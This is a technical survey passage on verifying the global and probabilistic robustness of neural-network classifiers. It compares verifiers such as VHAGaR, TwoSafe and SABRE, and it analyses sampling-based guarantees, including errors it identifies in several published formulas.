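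Both versions hold trivially if no input reaches the threshold. On the square of inputs from 0 to 1, the example network's |g| never exceeds 1, so τ = 1 satisfies both versions at every radius without guaranteeing anything. Similarly, if a perturbation can turn any image into any other, the smallest threshold of Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen lies just above the highest confidence the network reaches, so the guarantee applies to no input.

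Meaningless inputs can also raise the threshold τ, because the definitions cover every input in the domain. If the network is very confident about a noise pattern close to a decision boundary, τ has to exceed that confidence, even if every photograph would be safe at a lower threshold.

### Two runs instead of one

Local robustness is a safety property, which means that a single run of the network can show a violation. The output at the fixed input x is already known, so only a suitable x′ has to be run. A violation of global robustness is a pair of inputs, and detecting it requires both runs. This makes global robustness a 2-safety property, which is a type of hyperproperty, a requirement on sets of runs instead of individual runs. The absence of a universal adversarial perturbation, a single change that makes the network misclassify many images at once, is also a hyperproperty.

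The direct way to check a 2-safety property is to encode the network twice and search for a pair of inputs that violates the property, as Izza and Marques-Silva did with Marabou. With n ReLUs, the second copy raises the maximum number of activity patterns from 2ⁿ to 2²ⁿ. For n = 15, the maximum rises from 32,768 to about 1.07 billion.

A larger input region also makes the check harder, because fewer ReLUs are stable. In a small ball around one input, most ReLUs are often stable. If both inputs of the example network range from −1 to 1, however, the argument of each neuron ranges from −2 to 2, and the solver can fix neither neuron in either copy. Fukuda and colleagues counted the unstable ReLUs in two copies of a network with 2,068 ReLUs in total. On average, 17 were unstable when only one eighth of the inputs could change, and 406 when all the inputs could.

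Most combinations of patterns cannot occur, because the two inputs are close together. In the example with δ = 0.1, a neuron's arguments in the two copies differ by at most 0.2. The neuron can therefore be active in one copy and inactive in the other only where its argument is within 0.2 of zero. A solver that treats the copies separately has to derive this, and the methods below mainly work by supplying this information from the start.

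### Searching for the smallest confidence threshold

VHAGaR, the verifier of Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen, computes the smallest threshold with mixed-integer programming. The original problem contains the phrase "for all x", which such solvers cannot handle. Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen therefore search for the largest τ at which a violation exists:

maximise τ, subject to C_c(x) ≥ τ and C_c(T(x, θ)) ≤ 0 for some x and some θ in I.

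The solver chooses x and θ together. It can stop early and still return lower and upper bounds, as in the direct minimisation of r*.

Two additions make this practical. The first records relations between the copies. For example, if the perturbation turns one pixel black, all other pixels stay equal, so every neuron that does not depend on the black pixel has the same value in both copies. A neuron that receives the pixel with a positive weight has a lower or equal value in the perturbed copy. In a small network with a 4 × 4 image and six hidden neurons, these relations remove three of the twelve 0–1 variables.

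The other addition is an attack that has no fixed starting image. It takes a large set of images of class c with widely varying confidence and uses gradient steps to raise each image's confidence while looking for a perturbation that changes its class. The highest confidence among the successful images gives the solver a lower bound. Neuron states shared by more than 95% of the successful images give it a starting guess for the 0–1 variables.

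For an MNIST network with 540 neurons and a perturbation that blacks out part of the image, the plain encoding still had a large gap between its bounds after ten minutes. With both additions, the bounds met after 72 seconds.

With a three-hour limit, VHAGaR's average gap across six image networks of 20 to 2,077 neurons was 1.9, compared with 154.7 for Marabou combined with binary search. These gaps are differences between logits, so whether 1.9 is small depends on the margins a network typically produces. VHAGaR's lower bounds were 9.2 times as high as those from testing images in a dataset, and 25.6 times as high as those from random images. Setting τ just above the worst failure in a sample would therefore make it far too low.

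### Bounding the difference directly

A proof often needs only a bound on the difference between the two runs. A simple verifier bounds the output of each copy separately and subtracts the two ranges. Athavale and colleagues compute that the example network's output lies between 0 and 3 when both inputs are between 0 and 1 (the true maximum is 2). Subtracting two such ranges shows only that the outputs differ by at most 3, whatever δ is.

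The interleaved encoding that Wang, Huang and Zhu introduced in 2022 adds a variable for the difference between each neuron and its twin, and bounds these differences layer by layer. A linear layer transforms a difference exactly, and its biases cancel. For a ReLU, let t be the difference between the two arguments. The difference between the two outputs then lies between 0 and t. If t itself is known to lie between l < 0 and u > 0, two straight lines enclose all the possibilities:

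l·(u − t)/(u − l) ≤ difference of the outputs ≤ u·(t − l)/(u − l).

On the same square with δ = 0.1, write v for the difference between the two inputs. The first neuron is always active, so its outputs differ by exactly v1 + v2. For the second neuron, t = v1 − v2 lies between −0.2 and 0.2, and its outputs differ by at most (t + 0.2)/2. Adding the two gives

f(x) − f(x′) ≤ 1.5·v1 + 0.5·v2 + 0.1 ≤ 0.3.

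Swapping x and x′ gives the same bound in the other direction. The bound of 0.3 is above the true maximum of 0.2, but it is ten times tighter than the bound from separate copies.

### Differential halo zonotopes

Athavale and colleagues carry out this idea with zonotopes. A zonotope is a set of points of the form

centre + s₁·(vector 1) + s₂·(vector 2) + …, where each sᵢ ranges from −1 to 1.

Linear layers map zonotopes to zonotopes exactly. A ReLU that can be active or inactive adds one more term to cover the error of its linear approximation. VeryDiff, an earlier tool for comparing two different networks on the same input, tracks three zonotopes at once, one for each network and one for the difference.

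Two inputs to the same network need another starting point, and the obvious choices fail. Take one input coordinate from 0 to 1 and δ = 0.1. If x and x′ share the same term, they are always equal, and the proof covers no real change. If they have independent terms, the difference ranges from −1 to 1 instead of −0.1 to 0.1. If x′ is x plus an additional term, x′ can leave the domain and reach 1.1, which causes false alarms. The solution by Athavale and colleagues is

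x = 0.5 + 0.45·s₁ + 0.05·s₂ and x′ = 0.5 + 0.45·s₁ + 0.05·s₃.

The shared term sets a point between 0.05 and 0.95, and each input differs from it independently by up to 0.05, which is δ/2. Athavale and colleagues call the area around this point a halo. Both inputs stay between 0 and 1, and their difference, 0.05·(s₂ − s₃), stays between −0.1 and 0.1. Every permitted pair can also be written this way, with the midpoint of x and x′, moved inward if it is too close to the edge, as the shared point, so the encoding is exact.

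After the last layer, the tool, called TwoSafe, tests every ordered pair of different classes j and k. A linear program checks whether j can win confidently in one copy while k wins confidently in the other. Because softmax is not linear, the program instead requires a margin above ln(τ/(1 − τ)), which any softmax value above τ implies. The reverse holds only for two classes. With five classes and τ = 0.9, the required margin is about 2.2, but if all four other classes trail by exactly that much, the softmax value is only 0.69. The program may therefore include some inputs whose confidence is below τ, which can prevent a proof but cannot make one invalid. In the asymmetric version, the second threshold is 0.5, so its required margin is zero.

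If no linear program has a solution, the property holds. If one has a solution, TwoSafe runs the network on the corresponding inputs to check whether the violation is real. If it is not, TwoSafe splits the problem in two by dividing the range of one of the sᵢ, then tries again. With s₁ between −1 and 0, the inputs range from 0 to 0.55, and with s₁ between 0 and 1, they range from 0.45 to 1. This overlap ensures that no pair is lost, whereas cutting the input range at 0.5 and treating each half separately would miss the pair 0.48 and 0.52. Athavale and colleagues checked the proofs for the encoding and the splitting in Isabelle, a proof assistant.

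### Results for TwoSafe

The tests covered four networks, with l∞ changes and a two-hour limit. One network predicts whether law students pass the bar exam, one classifies particles at CERN's Large Hadron Collider (LHC), one belongs to ACAS Xu, and one recognises human activities from 561 sensor features (HAR). The table gives a selection of the results. Its last column shows a 2024 method that encodes the network twice and runs Marabou. Published tests of that method had gone no further than 15 ReLUs.

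| Network | Inputs | ReLUs | δ | τ | Asymmetric | Symmetric | 2024 method, asymmetric |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law school | 4 | 7 | 0.1 | 0.6 | proved, 1.5 s | proved, 2.0 s | proved, 2.0 s |
| LHC | 16 | 80 | 0.001 | 0.8 | timeout | proved, 58 s | false alarm |
| LHC | 16 | 80 | 0.001 | 0.9 | proved, 0.7 s | proved, 38 s | false alarm |
| ACAS Xu | 5 | 300 | 0.001 | 0.6 | timeout | proved, 6,914 s | timeout |
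| ACAS Xu | 5 | 300 | 0.001 | 0.7 | proved, 6,742 s | proved, 6,355 s | timeout |
| ACAS Xu | 5 | 300 | 0.001 | 0.99 | proved, 182 s | proved, 146 s | timeout |
| HAR | 561 | 500 | 0.01 | 0.6 | out of memory | violated, 11 s | out of memory |
| HAR | 561 | 500 | 0.01 | 0.8 | timeout | timeout | out of memory |
| HAR | 561 | 500 | 0.01 | 0.9 | timeout | proved, 11 s | out of memory |
| HAR | 561 | 500 | 0.01 | 0.99 | proved, 2.5 s | proved, 7.2 s | out of memory |

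The false alarms come from the older method's approximation of softmax, whose error grows with the number of classes and reaches 0.40 for five.

In the HAR results for δ = 0.01, the smallest threshold at which the symmetric version holds is between 0.6 and 0.9. TwoSafe ran out of memory checking the asymmetric version at 0.6, but that version must fail there too, because it implies the symmetric version, which is violated at 0.6.

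The asymmetric property implies the symmetric one, but it can be faster to prove. For the LHC network at τ = 0.9, the asymmetric proof took 0.7 seconds and the symmetric proof took 38 seconds. It therefore makes sense to try the asymmetric proof first and the symmetric one only if that fails.

Network size is a poor predictor of verification difficulty here. TwoSafe proved every verified HAR property without any splits. The HAR network was trained with a penalty on the absolute values of its weights, which is known to make verification easier. On the smaller but deeper ACAS Xu network, TwoSafe needed 2,838 splits for the symmetric version at τ = 0.99 and 168,798 at τ = 0.6.

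The ACAS Xu proofs may also be vacuous, because Athavale and colleagues found no input to that network that reaches the required confidence, though they found such inputs for the other three networks. The proofs cover only part of the input space, since three of the five normalised inputs vary over intervals of width 0.08 or less.

VHAGaR had already handled networks with up to 2,077 neurons when Athavale and colleagues described earlier global verifiers as limited to networks with at most tens of neurons. Their description is accurate for the 2024 method. The TwoSafe experiments do not include VHAGaR, and the two tools are hard to compare because VHAGaR uses the margin as confidence, covers a range of image transformations and often returns an interval instead of a verdict.

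### Branch and bound on differences

Branch and bound usually splits on whether a ReLU is active, but it can also split on differences between the two copies. SABRE, a tool by Fukuda and colleagues, picks a neuron and splits on whether its pre-activation value is larger in the first copy or the second.

One such split is enough for the example network. On the square of inputs from 0 to 1 with δ = 0.1, the relaxation gave a bound of 0.3 on the output change. Split on the sign of t = v1 − v2, the difference between the two arguments of the second neuron:

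- If t ≥ 0, the outputs of this neuron differ by at most t, and the total is at most (v1 + v2) + (v1 − v2) = 2·v1 ≤ 0.2.
- If t ≤ 0, the first copy's output is no larger than the second's, and the total is at most v1 + v2 ≤ 0.2.

This proves the exact tolerance of 0.2. But in general, the sign of t does not determine the difference between the outputs, which can still lie anywhere between 0 and t. SABRE can therefore run out of splits without proving or disproving the property. Splitting individual ReLUs in both copies eventually makes everything linear, so that approach can always finish if given enough time.

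SABRE chooses which neuron to split by estimating, from the dual of a linear program, how much each split would tighten the final bound. It settled 204 problems with this estimate and 116 when it chose neurons at random.

Fukuda and colleagues tested global output robustness for one output at a time on 817 problems. The time limits were 7 minutes for ACAS Xu, 10 minutes for MNIST, and between 30 minutes and 2 hours for the other two datasets. They first ran RaVeN, a verifier that bounds the differences without splitting, and then compared how much each kind of splitting added. The table gives the number of problems settled. For splitting on individual ReLUs, it shows the better of two variants.

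| Benchmark | Neurons | Problems | RaVeN alone | Added by splitting individual ReLUs | Added by SABRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 305 | 230 | 42 | 12 | 67 |
| MNIST, fully connected | 1,034 | 156 | 31 | 27 | 54 |
| MNIST, convolutional | 9,518 | 156 | 23 | 8 | 27 |
| CIFAR-10 | 4,862 | 158 | 10 | 31 | 23 |
| GTSRB | 6,287 | 117 | 9 | 24 | 33 |

Together, RaVeN and SABRE settled 319 of the 817 problems, or 39%. SABRE led except on CIFAR-10, where the result depended on the radius δ. At δ = 1/256, SABRE added 5 problems and each variant of individual splitting added 16. At δ = 3/256, SABRE added 8 and each variant added 4. Fukuda and colleagues attribute this to the large number of unstable ReLUs in the CIFAR-10 network. When the two inputs are almost equal, the differences are already small, and the uncertainty comes mostly from not knowing which ReLUs are active.

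The networks are far larger than those in the TwoSafe experiments, but for images the regions are far smaller. Each region contains only the images within a set l∞ distance of one chosen image, with distances ranging from 2/256 to 12/256. The proofs cover all pairs of nearby images inside the region, so they establish more than local robustness at its centre, but they do not apply to any image outside it.

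## Probabilistic and average-case definitions

The definitions so far allow no violations within a set, and verifiers often time out before they can prove there are none. A probabilistic definition instead bounds the probability of a violation. Its guarantee depends on whether the perturbation, the input or both are random.

### A random perturbation of a fixed input

Huang, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *ε-weakened Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*, keep the ball around an input x but allow the network to be wrong on a small share of it. Their ε is this share, written ρ here because ε already stands for the output tolerance. A network is ε-weakened robust at x with radius δ if

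(volume of the part of the ball with the correct label) / (volume of the ball) > 1 − ρ.

Equivalently, a point drawn uniformly at random from the ball gets a wrong label with probability below ρ. For discrete inputs, the number of points replaces the volume.

At a = (1, 0) in the example network, class B fills a fraction 1/4 − 1/(16δ²) of the l∞ ball of radius δ when δ ≥ 0.5. The maximal radius is 0.5 for label robustness, 0.51 for ρ = 1% and 0.65 for ρ = 10%. It is unlimited for ρ = 25%, because class B's fraction always stays below 25%.

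In high dimensions, ε-weakened robustness can differ greatly from label robustness. In 784 dimensions, a ball with half the radius of another has only 2⁻⁷⁸⁴, or about 10⁻²³⁶, of its volume. A network could therefore mislabel x and everything within δ/2 of it and still be ε-weakened robust at x for any practical ρ. Huang and colleagues use this to study misclassified images. For RegNetX, a CIFAR-10 classifier, about 4% of the misclassified images met the definition with ρ = 1% and an l∞ radius of 53 on the 0–255 pixel scale.

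The property can also fail at one radius and hold at a larger one. Class B takes up 48% of the l∞ ball of radius 0.3 around (0.51, 0), but only 27% of the ball of radius 10. Huang and colleagues search for the largest radius by bisection, which assumes that the share of failures grows with the radius. They acknowledge that this is usually true but unproven.

### Typical noise and the worst case

Suppose a flat decision boundary lies at distance 5 from x in 100 dimensions, and every coordinate receives independent Gaussian noise with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The noise vector has a typical length of √100 = 10, but it crosses the boundary only if its component toward the boundary exceeds 5. That component is a standard Gaussian variable, so the probability of crossing is 1 − Φ(5), or about 3 in 10 million. The other 99 components contribute almost all of the length but don't affect the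 class. A perturbation of length 5 aimed straight at the boundary is enough to reach it.

If a flat decision boundary lies at distance r from an input, Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ in each coordinate crosses it with probability Φ(−r/σ), regardless of the dimension d. But the typical length of the noise, σ√d, grows with the dimension, which is also why perturbations restricted to a random subspace must be longer to cross the boundary than unrestricted ones.

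A worst-case guarantee for the ball of radius 5 does not cover this noise either, because fewer than one noise vector in 10 trillion has a length of 5 or less.

When the decision boundary is curved, two inputs at the same distance from it can have different failure probabilities. In the example network, a and the origin are both 0.5 from the boundary in the l2 norm. Gaussian noise with σ = 0.5 changes the class of a with probability 13% and the class of the origin with probability 21%, because the boundary bends away from a and towards the origin.

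In *Testing robustness of predictions of trained classifiers against naturally occurring perturbations*, Scher and Trügler (2022) drew 10,000 perturbations of each test input in two small datasets and counted how often the trained classifiers' predicted label changed. Ranking the inputs by how often the label changed gave a partly different order from ranking them by distance to the nearest adversarial example.

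They also let the noise vary from input to input. For a network that predicts fog at Graz airport from ten weather variables, they estimated the uncertainty in each hour's data from ten alternative weather reconstructions. Many predictions almost never changed, and none changed in more than half of the noise draws.

### Why the exact question is still hard

Allowing exceptions does not make an exact answer easier to compute. Huang and colleagues prove that deciding ε-weakened robustness is PP-complete. PP contains the yes-or-no problems for which some fast randomised algorithm gives the right answer with probability above 1/2, and the PP-complete problems are the hardest of these.

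The algorithm for ε-weakened robustness flips a fair coin. On heads, it classifies a random point of the ball and returns "yes" if the label is correct. On tails, it returns "yes" with a probability just below ρ. If the network classifies a fraction s of the ball correctly, the probability of "yes" is just below (s + ρ)/2. With a suitable adjustment for ties, this exceeds 1/2 exactly when s > 1 − ρ. The excess can be exponentially small, so it may take exponentially many repetitions to tell which answer is more likely.

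The hardness proof starts from majority-SAT, the problem of deciding whether at least half of all assignments satisfy a logical formula. Huang and colleagues encode the formula in a ReLU network, much as in the 3-SAT construction for label robustness. The inputs are the variables, each 0 or 1, and the network returns the correct label exactly when every clause is true. The l∞ ball of radius 1 around the zero input contains every assignment, and the share of the ball with the correct label is the share of assignments that satisfy the formula. After a small change to the formula to handle exact ties, setting ρ = 1/2 reduces majority-SAT to deciding ε-weakened robustness.

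The detailed proof covers only countable input sets. For real-valued inputs, the corners of the box have zero volume, so this construction does not work as it stands.

PP contains both NP and the problem of deciding whether no violation exists, so deciding ε-weakened robustness exactly is at least as hard in the worst case as deciding label robustness. Sampling is fast because it decides only the cases where the share of failures is not too close to ρ.

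### What a finite sample proves

Suppose each of n independent draws violates the property with an unknown probability p. The probability that all n draws are free of violations is (1 − p)ⁿ. If a sample contains no violation, one can reject every p for which this probability is below α, such as 0.05. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = α gives a bound with confidence 1 − α:

p ≤ 1 − α^(1/n) ≈ ln(1/α)/n.

For n = 10,000, the bound is 0.0003 at 95% confidence and 0.00069 at 99.9%. At a rate of 0.0003, a network that receives a million inputs a day could still fail on 300 of them. Proving a rate below 1 in 10 million at 95% confidence takes about 30 million draws without a violation. In the Gaussian example, 10,000 draws contain no violation with probability 99.7%, even though a perturbation of half the typical length can cross the boundary.

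The bound does not depend on the number of input coordinates or the size of the network, so sampling can estimate how often violations occur even in high dimensions. Scher and Trügler say that sampling is "bound to fail" in high dimensions because exploring the area around an input would take too many draws, which is true of a search for the nearest violation.

Huang and colleagues use a test that allows some violations, and they set the probability of each kind of wrong verdict to 0.001. However, their formula uses the variance of one draw, p(1 − p), where it should use the standard deviation, √(p(1 − p)). For ρ = 0.001, the resulting test takes 8,991 draws and accepts up to 8 violations. A network that fails on exactly 0.1% of the ball would pass about 46% of the time instead of the intended 0.1%. With this many draws, a test that met the stated error rate could accept only samples with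 no violations. The published running times grow in step with the formula's sample sizes, so the experiments probably used it. The verdicts are still reasonable estimates, because a network with twice the permitted failure rate would pass less than 1% of the time.

The test is fast enough to use on large networks. On an 18-layer CIFAR-10 network, it took about 3 seconds per input for ρ = 0.001, compared with about 50 minutes for the verifier ERAN, which tries to prove full label robustness. On a smaller network, ERAN's proven radii were mostly below 2 on the 0–255 scale, while 70% of inputs passed the sampling test at radius 18.5. Part of that difference comes from ERAN's approximations, since its radii are only lower bounds on r*.

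*Certifying Global Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) uses adaptive multi-level splitting to estimate the frequency of violations too rare for ordinary sampling to find. The method draws perturbed inputs, keeps the 10% that come closest to changing the label, generates new samples from these, and repeats. Each round reaches events ten times rarer, so about 15 rounds reach an event with probability 10⁻¹⁵.

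Li and colleagues estimate that, for a classifier of handwritten characters, violations make up at most 10⁻⁵ of the ball around 95% of inputs and at most 10⁻¹⁵ of the ball around 73.5%. About a fifth of the inputs therefore have adversarial examples that 10,000 random draws would almost certainly miss. The estimates come from running the full method on 60 inputs and predicting the results for another 740 by regression.

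### A random input with a worst-case perturbation

The robust risk at radius δ is the probability that a random input x has a violation anywhere in its ball. If a violation means that N(x′) differs from the true class of x, this is the constant-in-the-ball risk of Gourdeau and colleagues, and

robust risk = classification risk + boundary risk.

The classification risk is the ordinary error rate. The boundary risk is the probability that the network classifies x correctly but the decision boundary lies within δ of x.

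Suppose the inputs of the example network are (t, 0), with t uniform between 0 and 1, and the true class is A when t > 0.6. The network predicts A when t > 0.5, so it misclassifies inputs between 0.5 and 0.6, and the classification risk is 10%. For δ = 0.1, inputs between 0.4 and 0.5 are classified correctly but lie within δ of the decision boundary, so the boundary risk is also 10%. The robust risk is the sum of the two, 20%.

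Robust risk also describes the distribution of the maximal radius. If misclassified inputs are given a radius of 0 and every other input x has a radius of r*(x), the robust risk at δ is the probability that the radius is below δ, apart from ties at exactly δ. Plotting the risk against δ shows the whole distribution, which contains more information than the average radius. For example, if one network has a radius of 0.25 at every input and another has a radius of 0 at half of the inputs and 0.5 at the rest, both have an average radius of 0.25, but at δ = 0.2 the first has a robust risk of 0% and the second has a robust risk of 50%.

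A non-constant classifier can have a small robust risk even though it cannot be stable around every input. On the horizontal axis, only t = 0.5 has a radius of zero, and a uniformly random t equals 0.5 with probability zero.

Computing the robust risk exactly would require r* at every possible input. In practice, certified accuracy gives a lower bound on the share of test inputs without a violation, and accuracy under attack gives an upper bound. By Hoeffding's inequality, the share observed on n independent inputs exceeds the true share by e or more with a probability of at most exp(−2ne²). For n = 10,000 and 95% confidence, e is 1.2 percentage points. A certified accuracy of 62.8% on 10,000 test images thus implies, with 95% confidence, that at least 61.6% of new images from the same source would be certified.

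### Both inputs random

Mangal, Nori and Orso (2019), in *Robustness of Neural Networks*, take both inputs from a distribution D and require the Lipschitz inequality to hold for most close pairs:

P(‖f(x′) − f(x)‖ ≤ L·‖x′ − x‖, given that ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ δ) ≥ 1 − ρ.

The example network satisfies this condition for L = 2 in the l∞ norm with probability 1. For L = 1 and a very small δ, the probability depends on D. If D is uniform on the square from −1 to 1, about 56% of close pairs satisfy the inequality. This share is 25% if all inputs come from the right quarter of the square and 100% if they come from the left.

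For images, close pairs may be too rare to sample. The two most similar MNIST test images are 0.33 apart in l∞, so none of the roughly 50 million pairs in the test set lies within δ = 0.1. Testing the condition then requires a model of D, and the result depends on how that model behaves in a region without data.

Mangal and colleagues propose encoding the network twice, computing a set that contains all violating pairs, and sampling mainly within it. They had not yet evaluated the method. If the input distribution D is unknown, they suggest proving the property for a standard distribution, but the guarantee then applies to that distribution and not to the inputs the network will receive.

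Mu and Lim (2025), in *Get Global Guarantees*, choose a pair that is easier to sample. They take a random labelled input (x, y), then a random x′ in the ball around x, and define Tower robustness as the probability that N(x′) = y. They point out that this is ordinary accuracy on inputs with added noise. The name refers to the tower law, which implies that averaging the accuracy within each ball over all the balls gives the overall accuracy.

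To bound this number, they first test for each image whether the failure share in its ball is at most ρ, with an error probability of at most α. If P is the share of images that pass, then

(1 − ρ)·(P − α)/(1 + α) < Tower robustness < 1 − ρ + ρ·P/(1 − α).

They compared six training methods on 10,000 test images each from MNIST (l∞ radius 0.1) and CIFAR-10 (8/255). On CIFAR-10, a method that trains on the most harmful of several random perturbations had the highest lower bound, at over 90.6%. Standard adversarial training came second, at slightly above 80%. With the default settings ρ = α = 0.1, the lower bound cannot exceed 74% even if every image passes, so these results must come from smaller values.

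The bounds are wider than necessary because a sign error in the derivation puts 1 + α where 1 − α would be valid. The error lowers the guarantee but does not invalidate it. More importantly, Tower robustness is a simple average, so one can estimate it directly, without choosing ρ. Testing one random perturbation of each of 10,000 independent test images gives an estimate within 1.4 percentage points at 95% confidence. The average also does not show how failures are distributed. A value of 90% could mean that every image fails for 10% of its perturbations, or that 10% of the images fail for all of them.

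### Robustness curves

In *Robustness of neural networks to random noise perturbations of their inputs*, Levene and Harris (2026) keep the test set fixed and add random noise to all of its numerical features, scaling the noise level σ by the spread of each feature. They define θ as the smallest number such that the mean squared error on the noisy test set is at most θ with 95% probability. A robustness curve plots θ divided by the error without noise against σ, for σ from 0 to 1.

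An S-shaped curve is then fitted to each result and rescaled to run from 0 to 1. A dataset's robustness index is the share of the noise range over which its curve lies below another curve, averaged over all the other curves. A higher index is meant to indicate more robustness. For datasets with several features, the table shows results with noise added to every numerical feature.

| Dataset | Noise level at which the error doubles | Robustness index |
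|---|---|---|
| Cancer deaths by year | 0.055 | 0.99 |
| Flu vaccination rates | 0.073 | 0.66 |
| Breast cancer | 0.303 | 0.40 |
| Heart disease | not reached (1.94 times at σ = 1) | 0.28 |
| MNIST | 0.153 | 0.17 |

The ranking is misleading because the rescaling removes the height of each curve. The network for cancer deaths ranks first although its error doubles at the lowest noise level. Before rescaling, its fitted maximum is 242 times the original error, compared with 2.2 times for heart disease. The noise level at which the error doubles is more informative, but it also depends on the original error, so a very accurate network can look fragile. The first two datasets contain only 31 points each, and Levene and Harris tested those networks on their training data. θ describes the average error over a whole dataset, which can stay low even when the network fails badly on a few inputs.

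### Assumptions about the distribution

A probability has no meaning until someone specifies where the draws come from. The guarantees above rely on several assumptions:

- The input distribution matches the intended use. Li and colleagues reject the uniform distribution over all images because most of it is meaningless. They use a program that generates human-like characters, so their results apply to characters of the kind it produces.
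- The perturbation distribution is realistic. A uniform draw from a ball and Gaussian noise can give different failure rates, and a sensor may be noisier at some temperatures than at others.
- The draws are independent. A thousand consecutive video frames contain far less evidence than a thousand unrelated images.
- Nobody used the test inputs to train or select the network. Otherwise, its failure rate on new inputs may be higher.
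- The distribution does not change after testing.

The last assumption matters most when the failure rate is very low. In the Gaussian example, doubling the noise level raises the probability of crossing from about 3 in 10 million to 0.6%, a factor of more than 20,000. At the original noise level, a constant error of length 2 towards the boundary, a fifth of the typical noise length, raises the probability to 0.13%. Sampling from the original distribution would not reveal either increase.

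### Accidents and attacks

Mangal and colleagues argue that worst-case definitions are too strict for networks without an adversary, since a violation at a very unlikely input may be acceptable. The argument is a good one in cases like a weather sensor, where the concern is how often random errors change the prediction. The worst-case radius does not measure this frequency, but sampling can estimate it, even for networks that no verifier can handle.

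The argument does not extend to security, because an attacker chooses the perturbation instead of sampling it at random. Szegedy and colleagues' MNIST network withstood random noise but misclassified every image after smaller, chosen changes. An attacker who can compute gradients needs only one region of misclassified inputs, however small a share of the ball it occupies. Randomised smoothing also relies on sampling, but its certified radius covers chosen perturbations as well.

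Robust risk averages over inputs but counts the worst perturbation of each, which makes it a compromise for systems that may face an attacker. The average is appropriate when the attacker has to work with whatever input arrives, but even a robust risk of 1% offers little protection if the attacker can also choose the input, since they can look for one in that 1%.
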